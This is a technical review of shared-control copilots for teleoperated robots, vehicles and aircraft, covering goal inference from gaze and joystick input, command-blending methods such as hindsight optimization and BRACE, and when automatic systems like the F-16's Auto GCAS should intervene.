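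Thirteen people used Casper to drive a two-armed mobile robot through three multi-step tasks. They succeeded in 88.9% of attempts, compared with 76.4% when they steered unaided and 45.0% with a Bayesian method that inferred intent from the gripper's distance to each object. The Bayesian method made errors such as directing pasta towards a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved nearer to the box than to the pan. A variant based on the noisy-rationality model performed about equally well in an offline test. People did worse with the Bayesian method than with no help, which shows how much wrong guesses can hurt performance.

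Casper predicts one step at a time, such as picking up an apple. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) predict both the step, which they call the ongoing action, and its purpose, which they call the ongoing mission, such as putting the apple on a plate rather than handing it to someone. Their model, VIM, describes both in free text, based on four moments from the operator's recent steering and a list of the steps already completed. They used 6,600 annotated episodes of robot recordings, keeping some for testing and training VIM on the rest. They scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the correct description, with 1 as a perfect match. VIM averaged 0.83 for actions and 0.82 for missions, while the best of six other models reached 0.58 and 0.56. On descriptions that were not in its training data, VIM scored 0.73 and 0.72.

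Jia and colleagues then used VIM on a real robot arm for five tasks, with five trials of each. Once the operator had approved the predicted mission, a separate policy took over. The operator steered for 35% less time with VIM's predictions than with GPT-4o's, and 40% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna's. This was partly because VIM responded in 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, while the other two took roughly two to three and a half. Less steering did not always make the task faster, because the policy moved more slowly than a skilled operator.

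In the VIM results, the model already scored 0.78 for both action and mission at the very start of an action, when it had a single view of the scene and no movement to go on. The scores had risen only to about 0.85 by the time the action was 95% complete. Much of the score must therefore come from what people usually do in such a scene. In Bayesian terms this is a better prior, and it may be where these models get their advantage. It helps when the operator wants something ordinary, but if she wants to put the pasta jar beside her laptop instead of by the cooking pot, it may lead the model to predict the wrong place. None of these experiments measured how much gaze would add to a prediction already based on camera images, though it could help when the operator wants something unusual.

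### Where the inference fails

Operators often look at things they don't want, such as the gripper, to check its position, or obstacles, to avoid hitting them. A designer can handle gripper checks fairly easily by modeling them as equally likely under every goal, so that they don't change the estimated probability of each goal. Looks at obstacles are harder to handle because, as Aronson and colleagues point out, gaze shows that an object matters to the task but not whether it is a target or something to avoid.

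When the software in Aronson and Admoni's experiment inferred the goal from gaze alone, its mistakes could reinforce themselves. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved towards it. While steering away, the person watched the gripper and the wrong cup to prevent a collision, and the software counted this as more evidence that they wanted that cup. One participant compared it to "trying to hold onto a slimy eel", and some gave in and took the wrong cup. Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze only for the first guess and ignoring it once the joystick distinguishes the goals, but they didn't test this. In the worked example, five joystick readings in favour of the cup would outweigh one fixation on the bottle, so a filter that uses both signals can recover, as long as it doesn't count every further glance as new evidence.

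The filter also fails when the operator wants something that isn't on its list of goals. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a filter that contains only the cup and the bottle has to split the probability between them even if she is reaching for a spoon. If her behaviour has a likelihood of only 0.01 under the cup and 0.02 under the bottle, the probability of the bottle still rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A designer can add a "something else" goal, with a moderate likelihood for any behaviour, and have the copilot hold back when that goal is the most probable. Casper and VIM avoid a fixed list by generating descriptions for each scene. But Casper can carry out only the skills in its library, and VIM gives no reliable measure of confidence in its predictions, so both depend on the operator to catch mistakes before the robot acts.

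A basic filter also assumes that the goal never changes. If the operator decides on the cup after a long approach to the bottle, the old evidence still favors the bottle. The usual correction allows a small chance that the goal has switched before each update. With a 5% chance per step, the belief of 0.99998 from the earlier example would fall below one half after eight joystick readings that favor the cup, instead of 50. The drawback is that the copilot can never become quite as sure of a goal that does not change.

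Bowman and Zhang (2025), in *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm*, try to detect when an operator changes goals. They model hand movement as a steady pull towards a goal, plus small random variation and occasional sudden jumps. They treat an unusually large jump as a sign that the operator has changed goals, and a hand that comes to rest away from every known object may indicate a goal missing from the system's list. They applied the method to 600 recorded movements by 25 operators, so they have yet to test it on people who are reacting to a robot's help.

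Even a robot that notices the change may be slow to act on it. When Zuo and colleagues changed the target mid-movement, Gaze2Act completed the new task in only 14 of 30 trials, while two language-guided methods succeeded five and four times.

Gaze causes a different kind of error when it serves as a command. People can't stop looking at things, so a system that acts on whatever they look at will sometimes select an object by accident. Designers often require a minimum dwell time, but lengthening it to prevent more accidental selections also slows the operator. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms*, reduce the risk by attaching small pictograms to objects, such as a "Drink" symbol on a cup, and requiring the person to look at the symbol and not just at the cup. In a test with one person from the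 research team and no moving robot, the software passed on the right object and task in about 97% of 74 selections. When the person and the robot's camera faced different scenes, no selection should have gone through, but 45 of 95 did.

A more direct way to prevent accidental choices is to require a separate confirmation. Gaze2Act waits for the spoken keyword, so the operator can look around freely the rest of the time. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment where people chose a target by looking at it and then confirmed it. They finished faster and reported a lower workload than with a joystick, but they placed objects less precisely, because the joystick let them keep adjusting the arm until the end. Confirmation also makes gaze somewhat less appealing, since the operator was not supposed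 to have to tell the copilot anything.

People may change where they look once they realise that the robot responds to their gaze. In *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), people used their gaze to direct a robot arm towards bottles on a shelf. Five of them described exaggerating their gaze to correct the arm, by looking past the place where they wanted it to go. Likelihoods estimated from natural gaze would be wrong for these people, since a look at the far edge of the shelf no longer means interest in whatever is there. A copilot can keep learning from each operator's gaze while it assists her, although she may then adapt to its new behaviour.

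Operators' gaze habits do not always change when a copilot responds to them. Eight of Aronson and Admoni's 12 participants noticed no response to their gaze in any condition, and several had forgotten that the tracker was there. Their habits probably stayed natural because they did not know that their eyes affected the arm. Operators who use such a copilot every day, or whose supplier explains how it works, will probably soon learn that it responds to their gaze.

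## Combining the operator's command with the copilot's

A copilot that has inferred a probable goal must still decide how to move the arm. It can average its command with the operator's, choose a movement that would help her reach any object she might want, or apply a rule learned in training. All of these methods rely on the copilot's estimate of her goal, so any of them can fail when that estimate is confident but wrong.

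### Linear blending

Engineers call the weighted average from the cup scene, u = (1 − γ) u_h + γ u_c, linear blending. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older kinds of assistance are versions of it. In a system that takes over to complete a grasp, for example, γ jumps from 0 to 1 near the object. In one that pushes the arm away from obstacles, γ is constant and the copilot's command always points away from them. The formula doesn't specify how γ should vary, and Dragan and Srinivasa proposed making it depend on the copilot's confidence in its prediction.

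Their experiment used a simple measure of confidence, based on the distance d to the object that the copilot predicts the operator wants:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

The copilot's confidence, c, is zero beyond a distance D from the object. If D is 40 centimetres, c is 0.25 at 30 centimetres and 0.75 at 10 centimetres. A timid copilot raises its weight, γ, as c grows but stops at a ceiling, so the operator always keeps some influence. An aggressive copilot takes full control as soon as c passes a threshold.

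Opposite commands can cancel out. If the operator tells the arm to move left at 10 centimetres a second and the copilot tells it to move right at the same speed, the arm stands still at γ = 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the operator can nearly always get it moving again by giving a different command. The exceptions are when the copilot opposes her every command with exactly the weight needed to cancel it, and when it takes full control and then stops moving.

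To compare timid and aggressive help, researchers asked eight students to grasp objects with a robot arm that followed the movements of their own arms. The students always had to fetch the farther of two objects on a table. In half of the tasks, the researchers told the copilot which object was the target. In the other half, the copilot predicted the nearer object until the student had moved the robot arm closer to the target. Some targets were easy to reach, and others were at the limit of what the interface allowed.

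Wrong predictions added an average of 30.1 seconds to a task, compared with 22.9 for a hard target. When the copilot was right, aggressive help was faster for every student on hard tasks and made little difference on easy ones. It was slower when the copilot was wrong, and 19.4 seconds slower over all tasks, but the copilot was wrong half the time by design. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would save time overall if the copilot were wrong less than 16% of the time. Given both figures, aggressive help must have saved roughly 9 seconds when the copilot was right and added roughly 48 when it was wrong.

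The students mostly preferred the mode in which they were faster. They disagreed about easy tasks with a correct copilot. Some chose timid help, though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive copilot's movements without realising that they were no longer steering. Dragan and Srinivasa's shorter account of the study, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, adds that students stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing it go wrong, and couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. Eight students are too few to estimate the 16% figure precisely, and it would change with the task. The asymmetry behind it is probably more general, because an operator has to notice a wrong movement and undo it before she can make the right one.

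Aggressive help also made the goal harder to infer, since students moved less precisely when the copilot controlled most of the movement. But they quickly moved against it when it headed for the wrong object. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest using this resistance as an early warning. A copilot can compare the direction it is commanding with the direction the arm is actually moving, and a growing mismatch suggests that it has the wrong goal.

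The standard objection to linear blending is that averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, even when the copilot's predictions are correct. Suppose a drone is flying towards a tree and has to pass at least one metre to either side of the centre of the trunk. The operator steers to pass two metres to the left, and the copilot two metres to the right. If γ is the copilot's share of the blended command, the drone passes 4γ − 2 metres to the right of the centre, so it hits the tree at any γ between 0.25 and 0.75. A copilot that raises its share gradually has to pass through that range.

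Averaging the two commands is reliable only if the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that every mixture of two safe commands is also safe. An obstacle between two safe paths makes the set non-convex. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) raises this objection and adds that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will be unsafe. Linear blending is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

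One remedy is to consider more than one route. Linear blending commits the copilot to a single plan, so if that plan passes the tree on the right, the copilot cannot help an operator who goes left. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) instead uses a joint probability distribution over what the operator, the copilot and moving obstacles may do, and shows that linear blending is a special case. This lets the copilot switch from its best route to one that is nearly as good and agrees with the operator's. Another remedy is to keep the average but forbid any movement that would bring the machine too close to an obstacle.

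### Helping before the goal is known

A copilot that assists only towards its best guess of the operator's goal can give little help while it is unsure. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) introduced a method that assists towards all the possible goals at once, in proportion to their probabilities. The grasping and feeding system described at the start of this report uses this method.

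The method treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when something important is hidden, in this case the operator's goal. Solving such a model exactly usually takes far too much computation. Javdani and colleagues therefore pretend that the copilot will learn the goal immediately after its next movement. The expected cost of a movement a is then a simple sum over the goals:

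Q(a) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(a)

Here b(g) is the belief in goal g, and Q_g(a) is the cost of making movement a now and then taking the best route to g. The copilot picks the movement with the lowest total.

In the cup scene, suppose the cost is the remaining distance to the object the operator wants. The gripper starts 20 centimetres short of both objects, with the cup 10 centimetres to the left and the bottle 10 centimetres to the right. Moving one centimetre ahead brings the gripper about 0.9 centimetres closer to both objects, so it helps whichever one the operator wants. Moving one centimetre to the right brings the gripper about 0.45 centimetres closer to the bottle but about 0.45 centimetres farther from the cup. With a belief of 0.71 that the operator wants the bottle, the expected gain from moving right is (0.71 − 0.29) × 0.45, or about 0.19 centimetres. The copilot therefore moves mainly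 ahead and drifts a little to the right.

Once the gripper is level with the objects and halfway between them, moving ahead no longer helps. Moving a centimetre to the right has an expected gain of 0.42 centimetres at the same belief and none at a belief of 0.5. In this position the method behaves like blending, with help that grows with the difference between the two probabilities.

The cost also penalizes the square of any departure from the operator's command. With this penalty, the copilot in effect adds to her command, whereas linear blending scales her command down and then adds the copilot's. The arm also keeps moving if she lets go of the joystick.

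Because the copilot acts as if it will soon know the goal, it never moves just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people would probably find it frustrating to be tested. They also update the copilot's belief about the goal only from the operator's inputs, not from the arm's motion. Otherwise the copilot's own movement towards the bottle would count as evidence that she wanted it, reinforcing the belief that caused the movement.

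A study compared hindsight optimization with linear blending in ten people who had experience with robotics but not with this system. The participants used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. With hindsight optimization, they were significantly faster and used significantly less joystick input.

Participants tended to prefer blending, even though they knew that hindsight optimization was faster. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization). They also reported feeling more in control with blending, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own" when using hindsight optimization. The preference was not statistically significant, but Javdani and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

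People who liked the method had changed how they steered, letting the arm advance by itself and giving only enough input to direct it to the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the copilot. For one such person, Javdani and colleagues calculated what the copilot would have done if it had known the true goal, and the person's inputs sometimes opposed those actions too. The copilot was apparently approaching the right object in a way this person didn't want, which better goal prediction would not fix.

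Part of the difference in speed may come from the version of blending chosen for the comparison. It used the distance-based confidence described above, so it gave no help at the starting position, whereas hindsight optimization helped from the first moment. A version based on the probability of the goal could have started helping earlier and would have been a closer comparison.

Human studies also cover few layouts. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used a search program to find cases where assistance fails, varying the positions of two bottles and the errors in a simulated operator's input (*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*). As they expected, hindsight optimization took the arm to the wrong bottle when the input was very noisy. They were surprised that the robot could also fail to reach the right bottle with a nearly perfect operator,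 when one bottle stood directly behind the other. They reproduced some of the failures on a real robot and traced them to details of the implementation, so the failures may not affect every version of the method.

### Letting uncertainty set the weights

The Amazon study by Genua and colleagues combines the two approaches. It assists towards all the goals, and it sets the operator's weight by how uncertain the copilot is. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the belief, divided by its largest possible value:

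Ĥ = −Σ b(g) log b(g) / log n

Ĥ is 1 when all n possible goals are equally likely and 0 when the copilot assigns one of them a probability of 1. The operator's weight is Ĥ and the copilot's is 1 − Ĥ. The table applies this rule to the unrounded beliefs calculated earlier for the cup and the bottle.

| Evidence | Belief in the bottle | Operator's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A joystick command and a fixation on the bottle | 0.71 | 0.87 |
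| The same evidence twice | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| The same evidence three times | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| One glance, wrongly counted as ten separate pieces of evidence | 0.99998 | 0.0003 |

The last row shows the danger of this rule. Entropy measures how concentrated a belief is, and a wrong belief can be as concentrated as a right one. After a single miscounted glance, the operator would have almost no direct influence on the arm until many joystick readings had corrected the belief. Genua and colleagues' filter does update its belief at every time step, so evidence builds up during a long look. A smoothing term slows this build-up but does not prevent it.

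The weights enter a method called model predictive control, in which software plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. At each of ten steps, the planner tries to keep this cost low:

Ĥ ‖p − p_h‖² + (1 − Ĥ) Σ b(g) ‖p − g‖²

Here p is the planned position of the gripper, p_h is the position that the operator's joystick commands, and g is the position of each object. The planner also has to stay within limits on speed, height and distance from obstacles, so it can't steer into a tree even if an average position would lead there.

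If none of those limits applies, the optimal position is a weighted average of the operator's commanded position, with weight Ĥ, and the belief-weighted average of the objects' positions. The method is therefore close to linear blending with γ = 1 − Ĥ. When the belief that the bottle is the target is 0.71 and the objects are 20 centimetres apart, the copilot pulls towards a point 5.8 centimetres short of the bottle, where there is nothing to grasp. This does little harm, because the copilot has only 13% of the weight at that stage.

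The problem gets worse with more objects. Suppose there are six, as in Genua and colleagues' settings, and the copilot has ruled out four and gives the other two equal probability. Ĥ is then log 2 / log 6, or 0.39, so the copilot gets 61% of the weight while it pulls towards the midpoint between the two. Dividing by log n makes the scale run from 0 to 1 for any number of goals, but the same value can correspond to very different situations.

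In the trial, 20 people steered the arm to pick three items from a tote in a fixed order. The trial compared the entropy method with two others. The proximity method left the operator in full control until the gripper was near the target, then finished the approach by itself. The other method weighted its help by the distance to every item. The results below are averages for each item.

| | Entropy method | Proximity method | Distance method |
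|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Path of the gripper | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The entropy method was much faster than both, but people's answers did not differ significantly between it and the proximity method on any of the ten questions about control, workload and the robot's behaviour. This can count in favour of the entropy method, since the copilot's average share was 0.68, against 0.23 for the proximity method, and people didn't seem to feel that they had lost anything.

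The speed results are limited evidence about intent inference. The proximity method is given its target in advance, so it had no goal to guess and was slower mainly because it started helping late. The distance method sometimes pulled the gripper towards the wrong item because the items lay close together. The trial is therefore good evidence for helping early, and for using a belief instead of distance in a crowded tote.

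Genua and colleagues did not test a version that inferred the goal from motion alone, so their results don't show whether gaze helped. They plan to run that test next. The copilot reached 90% confidence after 2.6 seconds on average, but joystick input alone might have been enough for that. At 90% confidence among six items, the operator's command has a weight of at most 0.27, so the copilot probably did most of the steering for the rest of each reach.

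### Copilots that learn how much to help

In all of these methods, a designer chose the rule that turns a belief into help. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, can replace that rule. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) credits Reddy, Dragan and Levine with the standard early version. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues trained a copilot with people in the loop on a lunar-landing game and a quadrotor task. The copilot had no list of goals and no explicit belief, and learned what the operator was trying to do only through the reward.

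Later copilots use diffusion models, networks that generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In 2024, McMahan and colleagues presented one called IDA, which replaces the operator's action only when it rates its own as better. Both methods now serve mainly as baselines for newer ones.

Farhadi and colleagues' own copilot, BRACE, returns to an explicit belief about the operator's goal. A Bayesian filter infers this belief from her movements, using the noisy-rationality model. A neural network then computes γ from the whole belief, the state of the machine and the nearby obstacles. The final command is the usual linear blend of the operator's action and that of an expert policy, software trained to do the task well by itself. Training rewards BRACE for progress and for giving the true goal a high probability, and penalizes it for collisions, for helping far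 from any target and for high values of γ.

The main novelty is training the filter and the network together. If a belief leads to badly timed help, training changes both the belief and the rule that uses it. In one test, this raised the success rate from 81.5% with a fixed filter to 94.9%. However, the belief is no longer purely an estimate of what the operator wants. A belief of 0.9 that she wants the bottle may come to mean that acting as if she wanted it earns a high reward, even if she wants it in fewer than 90% of such cases. The reward for identifying the true goal should limit this drift.

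Farhadi and colleagues also prove two theorems about the best γ. The first is that the best γ falls as the copilot's uncertainty about the goal rises, and increases as obstacles and other constraints become more severe. The proof assumes that the benefit of help varies smoothly with γ and has a clear peak, that help becomes more valuable as constraints tighten, and that extra help is worth more for the operator's true goal than for the average goal.

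The result depends heavily on these assumptions. The assumption about constraints nearly restates the conclusion. For uncertainty, the proof considers only beliefs that become more concentrated on the true goal. It doesn't cover a copilot that grows more certain of the wrong goal, in which case increasing help with certainty makes matters worse. The result also fails when all the goals call for the same movement. When the gripper is well short of both the cup and the bottle, moving it forward helps equally with either, so the copilot has no reason to wait, as hindsight optimization shows.

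The second theorem compares a copilot that uses the whole belief with one that uses only the most likely goal. Suppose the bottle stands among obstacles, so the best γ for reaching it is 0.8, while the best γ for the cup is 0.2. Let the loss be the squared distance from the best γ. With a belief of 0.71 that the goal is the bottle, a copilot that ignores the cup chooses 0.8, and its expected loss is 0.29 × 0.6², or 0.104. A copilot that uses the whole belief chooses the weighted average, 0.626, which lowers the expected loss to 0.074.

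The second copilot can never do worse on average than the first, because it chooses whichever γ has the best expected result. Its advantage here is 0.030, the difference between the two losses. Farhadi and colleagues' formula for the advantage would give 0.074, because it calculates the second copilot's own loss instead of that difference. The theorem is right about which copilot does better, but the formula overstates the benefit in this example. Both results also assume that the belief is correct, meaning that a goal with probability 0.71 is the operator's goal 71% of the time.

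To test BRACE with people, Farhadi and colleagues asked 12 participants to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target with a game controller.

| Condition | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Operator sets γ by hand | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| Reinforcement learning (Reddy, Dragan and Levine's method) | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| Diffusion copilot (IDA) | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

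BRACE gave little help at the start of a movement, with an average γ of 0.28, and raised it to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. This caution was justified because the filter was less accurate early on. On recorded test movements, it identified the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% after half. Its error rate at the quarter mark, about 25%, was higher than the 16% at which aggressive help stopped being beneficial in Dragan and Srinivasa's study, although the two tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Participants rated BRACE highly, which Farhadi and colleagues largely attribute to a display of the inferred goal and the current level of help. A few still preferred to steer without help.

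In a follow-up, five people did the cursor task with a joystick that senses force. The tests with robot arms used simulated operators. In one, a two-jointed arm reached 4.8 targets a minute with BRACE, 3.7 with IDA and 2.4 without help. The simulated operator in that test was the expert policy with random noise added to its actions, so a copilot could help just by filtering out the noise. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a copilot would help a person with her own intentions. In a simulated task of placing a cube in one of three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for the reinforcement-learning copilot and 68% for IDA. In a maze with many clustered targets, which tested the second theorem more directly, using the whole belief improved the success rate by 13.1% over using only the most likely goal. The improvement was only 1.1% when the copilot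 was fairly certain of the goal.

Blending can also help train the robot. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a person watches a robot carry out a task and steps in when it goes wrong. The software blends the person's correction with the robot's action, carries out the result and uses it as a training example. The method needs no list of goals, because the person's corrections supply the direction.

A copilot can help most when the operator's signal is poor. A brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands, is an extreme case. *SAPS* (2026), which blends an operator's commands with those of a pretrained robot model, cites earlier work in which shared control let people direct a many-jointed arm through electrodes implanted in the brain. Farhadi and colleagues also used 798 cursor movements that 23 people had made through scalp electrodes to give one of their simulated operators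 realistic errors. But a noisy signal contains less information about what the operator wants, so the copilot has to rely more on its prior assumptions and the operator has less power to correct it.

### How much the copilot does alone

A better score with assistance may only show that the copilot did the task. The operator might do little more than indicate the goal, and in some experiments even that is unnecessary. In the Amazon trial, the items and their order were fixed in advance, so software given the list could in principle have done the picking without an operator. Researchers can check for this by giving the copilot the goal and letting it work alone.

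| Study | Participants | Operator alone | Copilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa, timid and aggressive help | 8 | In training only | No |
| Javdani and colleagues, hindsight optimization | 10 | In training only | No |
| Genua and colleagues, entropy weights | 20 | No | No |
| Farhadi and colleagues, BRACE | 12 | Yes | In a separate test |

Farhadi and colleagues tested separately whether BRACE merely copies its expert policy. The best expert succeeded 100% of the time alone and 98.2% of the time as part of BRACE. With an expert that good, the operator's steering doesn't raise the success rate, so there must be other reasons for involving her. She may be the only one who can say what the goal is, or she may want to steer. *SAPS* cites a study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

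The researchers then weakened the expert in three ways. An expert that planned less far ahead succeeded 82.4% of the time alone and 94.1% with BRACE. The figures were 73.6% and 92.8% for an expert with delayed reactions, and 63.1% and 90.5% for one with random errors. If the operators in this test were about as good as the unaided participants in the cursor study, who succeeded 72.1% of the time, the combination did better than either the operator or the copilot alone. This is the clearest sign of such a benefit in these four studies.

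## When a copilot should intervene

Some copilots continuously adjust their share of the command. Others leave the operator's command alone until there is a reason to act, so their designers have to decide what counts as a reason. A copilot intervenes when it changes, limits or replaces the operator's command. Highlighting and warning don't alter the command, but they raise the same timing problem, so the table lists them as the two mildest forms of intervention.

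| Form | What the copilot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Makes something on a display stand out | A red box blinks around a late air strike on a commander's timeline |
| Warn | Signals danger and calls for action | A cockpit alarm sounds when the ground is too close |
| Resist | Adds a force to the controls that the operator can overcome | A gas pedal pushes back as the car ahead gets closer |
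| Limit | Lets the command through only up to a boundary | Flight software stops the aircraft from banking too steeply |
| Replace | Applies its own command instead | A fighter jet rolls level and pulls up by itself |

Milder forms of intervention, such as warnings, do less harm when they turn out to be unneeded, but they work only if the operator notices and responds. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source software that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, warnings have saved many lives but don't help a pilot who is disoriented, distracted or unable to control the aircraft.

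### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that harm will follow if the copilot does nothing. Let C_miss be the cost of a harm that an intervention would have prevented, and C_false the cost of an unneeded intervention. Holding back then costs p × C_miss on average, and intervening costs (1 − p) × C_false. Intervening is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed intervention is as bad as a false alarm, the copilot should act once harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the copilot should act once the probability of harm exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

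A threshold this low can justify a copilot that is usually wrong when it acts. Suppose 1% of the time a driver is so inattentive that she will crash without help. A detector catches 95% of these moments and stays silent in 95% of the others. Over 10,000 checks, the results would be as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerously inattentive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Attentive enough | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
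| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The copilot should act on every alarm, because the probability of harm after an alarm is 16%, eight times the threshold. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, so about five interventions in six are unneeded. But if a false alarm is a loss of 1 unit and a miss is a loss of 50, acting on every alarm loses 745 units over the 10,000 checks, compared with 5,000 for never intervening and 9,900 for always intervening.

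The result depends on what the detector detects. If it detects inattention, and only one inattentive moment in ten would have ended in a crash, the probability of harm after an alarm is 1.6%. This is below the threshold, so the copilot should not intervene.

Each intervention also has its own threshold. Suppose a crash still counts as 50 units of harm, an unneeded takeover as 5, and an unneeded highlight as 0.1. Suppose also that a needed highlight prevents 30% of crashes and a needed takeover prevents 95%. A highlight is then worthwhile once the probability of a crash exceeds 0.7%, and a takeover is better than a highlight above 13%. This is a reason to design copilots that start with a mild signal and escalate as the danger becomes clearer.

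### When false alarms drive operators away

The calculation assumes that the operator keeps the system on through 495 false alarms. But the FAA VAIL Project's introduction says research has shown that pilots turn off automatic systems that constantly interfere with normal flying. It adds that repeated unneeded pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot, which would raise C_false.

Suppose the designer makes the detector stricter, so that it catches only 80% of the dangerous moments but stays silent in 99.5% of the others. It gives about 50 false alarms instead of 495 and misses 20 dangerous moments instead of 5. If drivers leave both detectors on, the stricter one has the higher total penalty, about 1,050 units compared with 745. But if drivers switch the original off half the time, its penalty rises to about 2,870. The stricter detector becomes the better choice once drivers switch the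 original off more than about 7% of the time, provided that they leave the stricter one on.

The threshold rule is right for a single decision but can mislead a designer who applies it thousands of times to the same person. Each false alarm may make that person more likely to ignore later warnings, which has much the same effect as switching them off.

### Three grounds for acting

The rule needs a probability of harm, or something that can stand in for one. Designers have used three main kinds of evidence.

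| Ground for acting | What the copilot must know | How early it can act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is about to cross a safety boundary | How the machine moves, where the boundary is and how others will move | Usually in the last seconds | Harms that the boundary doesn't cover |
| The copilot's command is better whatever the goal | Every possible goal, and how good each command is for it | As soon as the operator gives a poor command | Commands that are wrong for her goal but right for another |
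| The operator has missed something | Where she is looking and which events matter | Before she gives a wrong command | Things she has looked at without noticing |

### Parallel autonomy

A copilot can guard a safety boundary without inferring the operator's goal. Under the principle of minimal intervention, which *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) describes for cars, the driver has full control as long as her input doesn't violate the safety constraints.

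In *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues turned this into an optimization problem. Ten times a second, their software plans the car's next nine seconds. It looks for the plan closest to the driver's current steering and acceleration, among those that keep the car on the road, stay within its physical limits and hold the probability of a collision below a set value. The software represents every other road user as an ellipse, which it makes larger for times further ahead because the road user's position is less certain.

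The copilot can't predict what the driver will do next, so her current command dominates only about the first half second of the plan. After that, the plan mostly moves the car forward along the lane. This lets the copilot check whether the car can continue safely without guessing where she wants to go. It also nudges the car slightly towards the middle of the road, so the intervention isn't strictly minimal.

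A person drove the simulated car with a real steering wheel and pedals. In one scenario, an aggressive driver tried to turn left through oncoming traffic. The copilot stopped the car, waited for a gap and then let the driver merge. With a calm driver, it changed almost nothing and let her wait at the junction longer than safety required. In 50 randomly generated scenarios with deliberately unsafe inputs, there were no collisions.

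Fifty runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The simulation also gave the copilot the exact positions of the road edges and the other cars, along with predictions of where those cars would go. On a real road the copilot would have to estimate all of this, and its errors could make it miss a danger or brake unnecessarily. Schwarting and colleagues show that the software let the car merge in front of another vehicle when it ignored the uncertainty in its predictions, but prevented the same merge when it included that uncertainty.

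### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the best record of any system of this kind. It prevents pilots who are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*).

The FAA VAIL Project lists three requirements for such a system in order of priority, and says that the F-16 uses the same order:

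1. Do no harm. If the system can't trust its sensors, it stays out.
2. Do not interfere. It acts only when a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

Ranking the system's purpose, preventing crashes, last makes sense if pilots would disable a system that intervened early and often. A crash is far worse than an unneeded pull-up, so weighing those two harms alone would favour intervening that way.

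The trigger logic achieves this by predicting the escape instead of the crash. In the open-source version, described in the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, the software continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape manoeuvre now. It looks up the highest terrain near each point of that path and adds a safety buffer, usually a couple of hundred feet, for errors in position, terrain data, timing and the prediction itself. The software doesn't intervene as long as the escape path clears the terrain and buffer, even if the pilot is flying straight at a mountain.

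Slower aircraft can't climb as steeply as a fighter but can turn tightly, so the software calculates three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. If a ridge rules out the left turn and then the straight climb, the software still waits because the right turn remains. It commands the right turn only when that path also touches the buffer. Before acting, it checks for faults and for signs that the aircraft is landing.

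Unlike the simple threshold rule, which is based on a choice between acting now and never acting, the system allows the copilot to wait, which has little downside here. If the copilot could still prevent the crash a second later, it should usually wait, since the pilot may recover in the meantime. This delay requires the buffer, which has to cover everything that could go wrong with a last-moment escape.

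An F-16 has enough thrust to need only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during training and was less than four seconds from death when his aircraft performed this manoeuvre automatically. His instructor couldn't tell at first whether the student had woken up or the system had acted, and found out only from the recording of the cockpit display.

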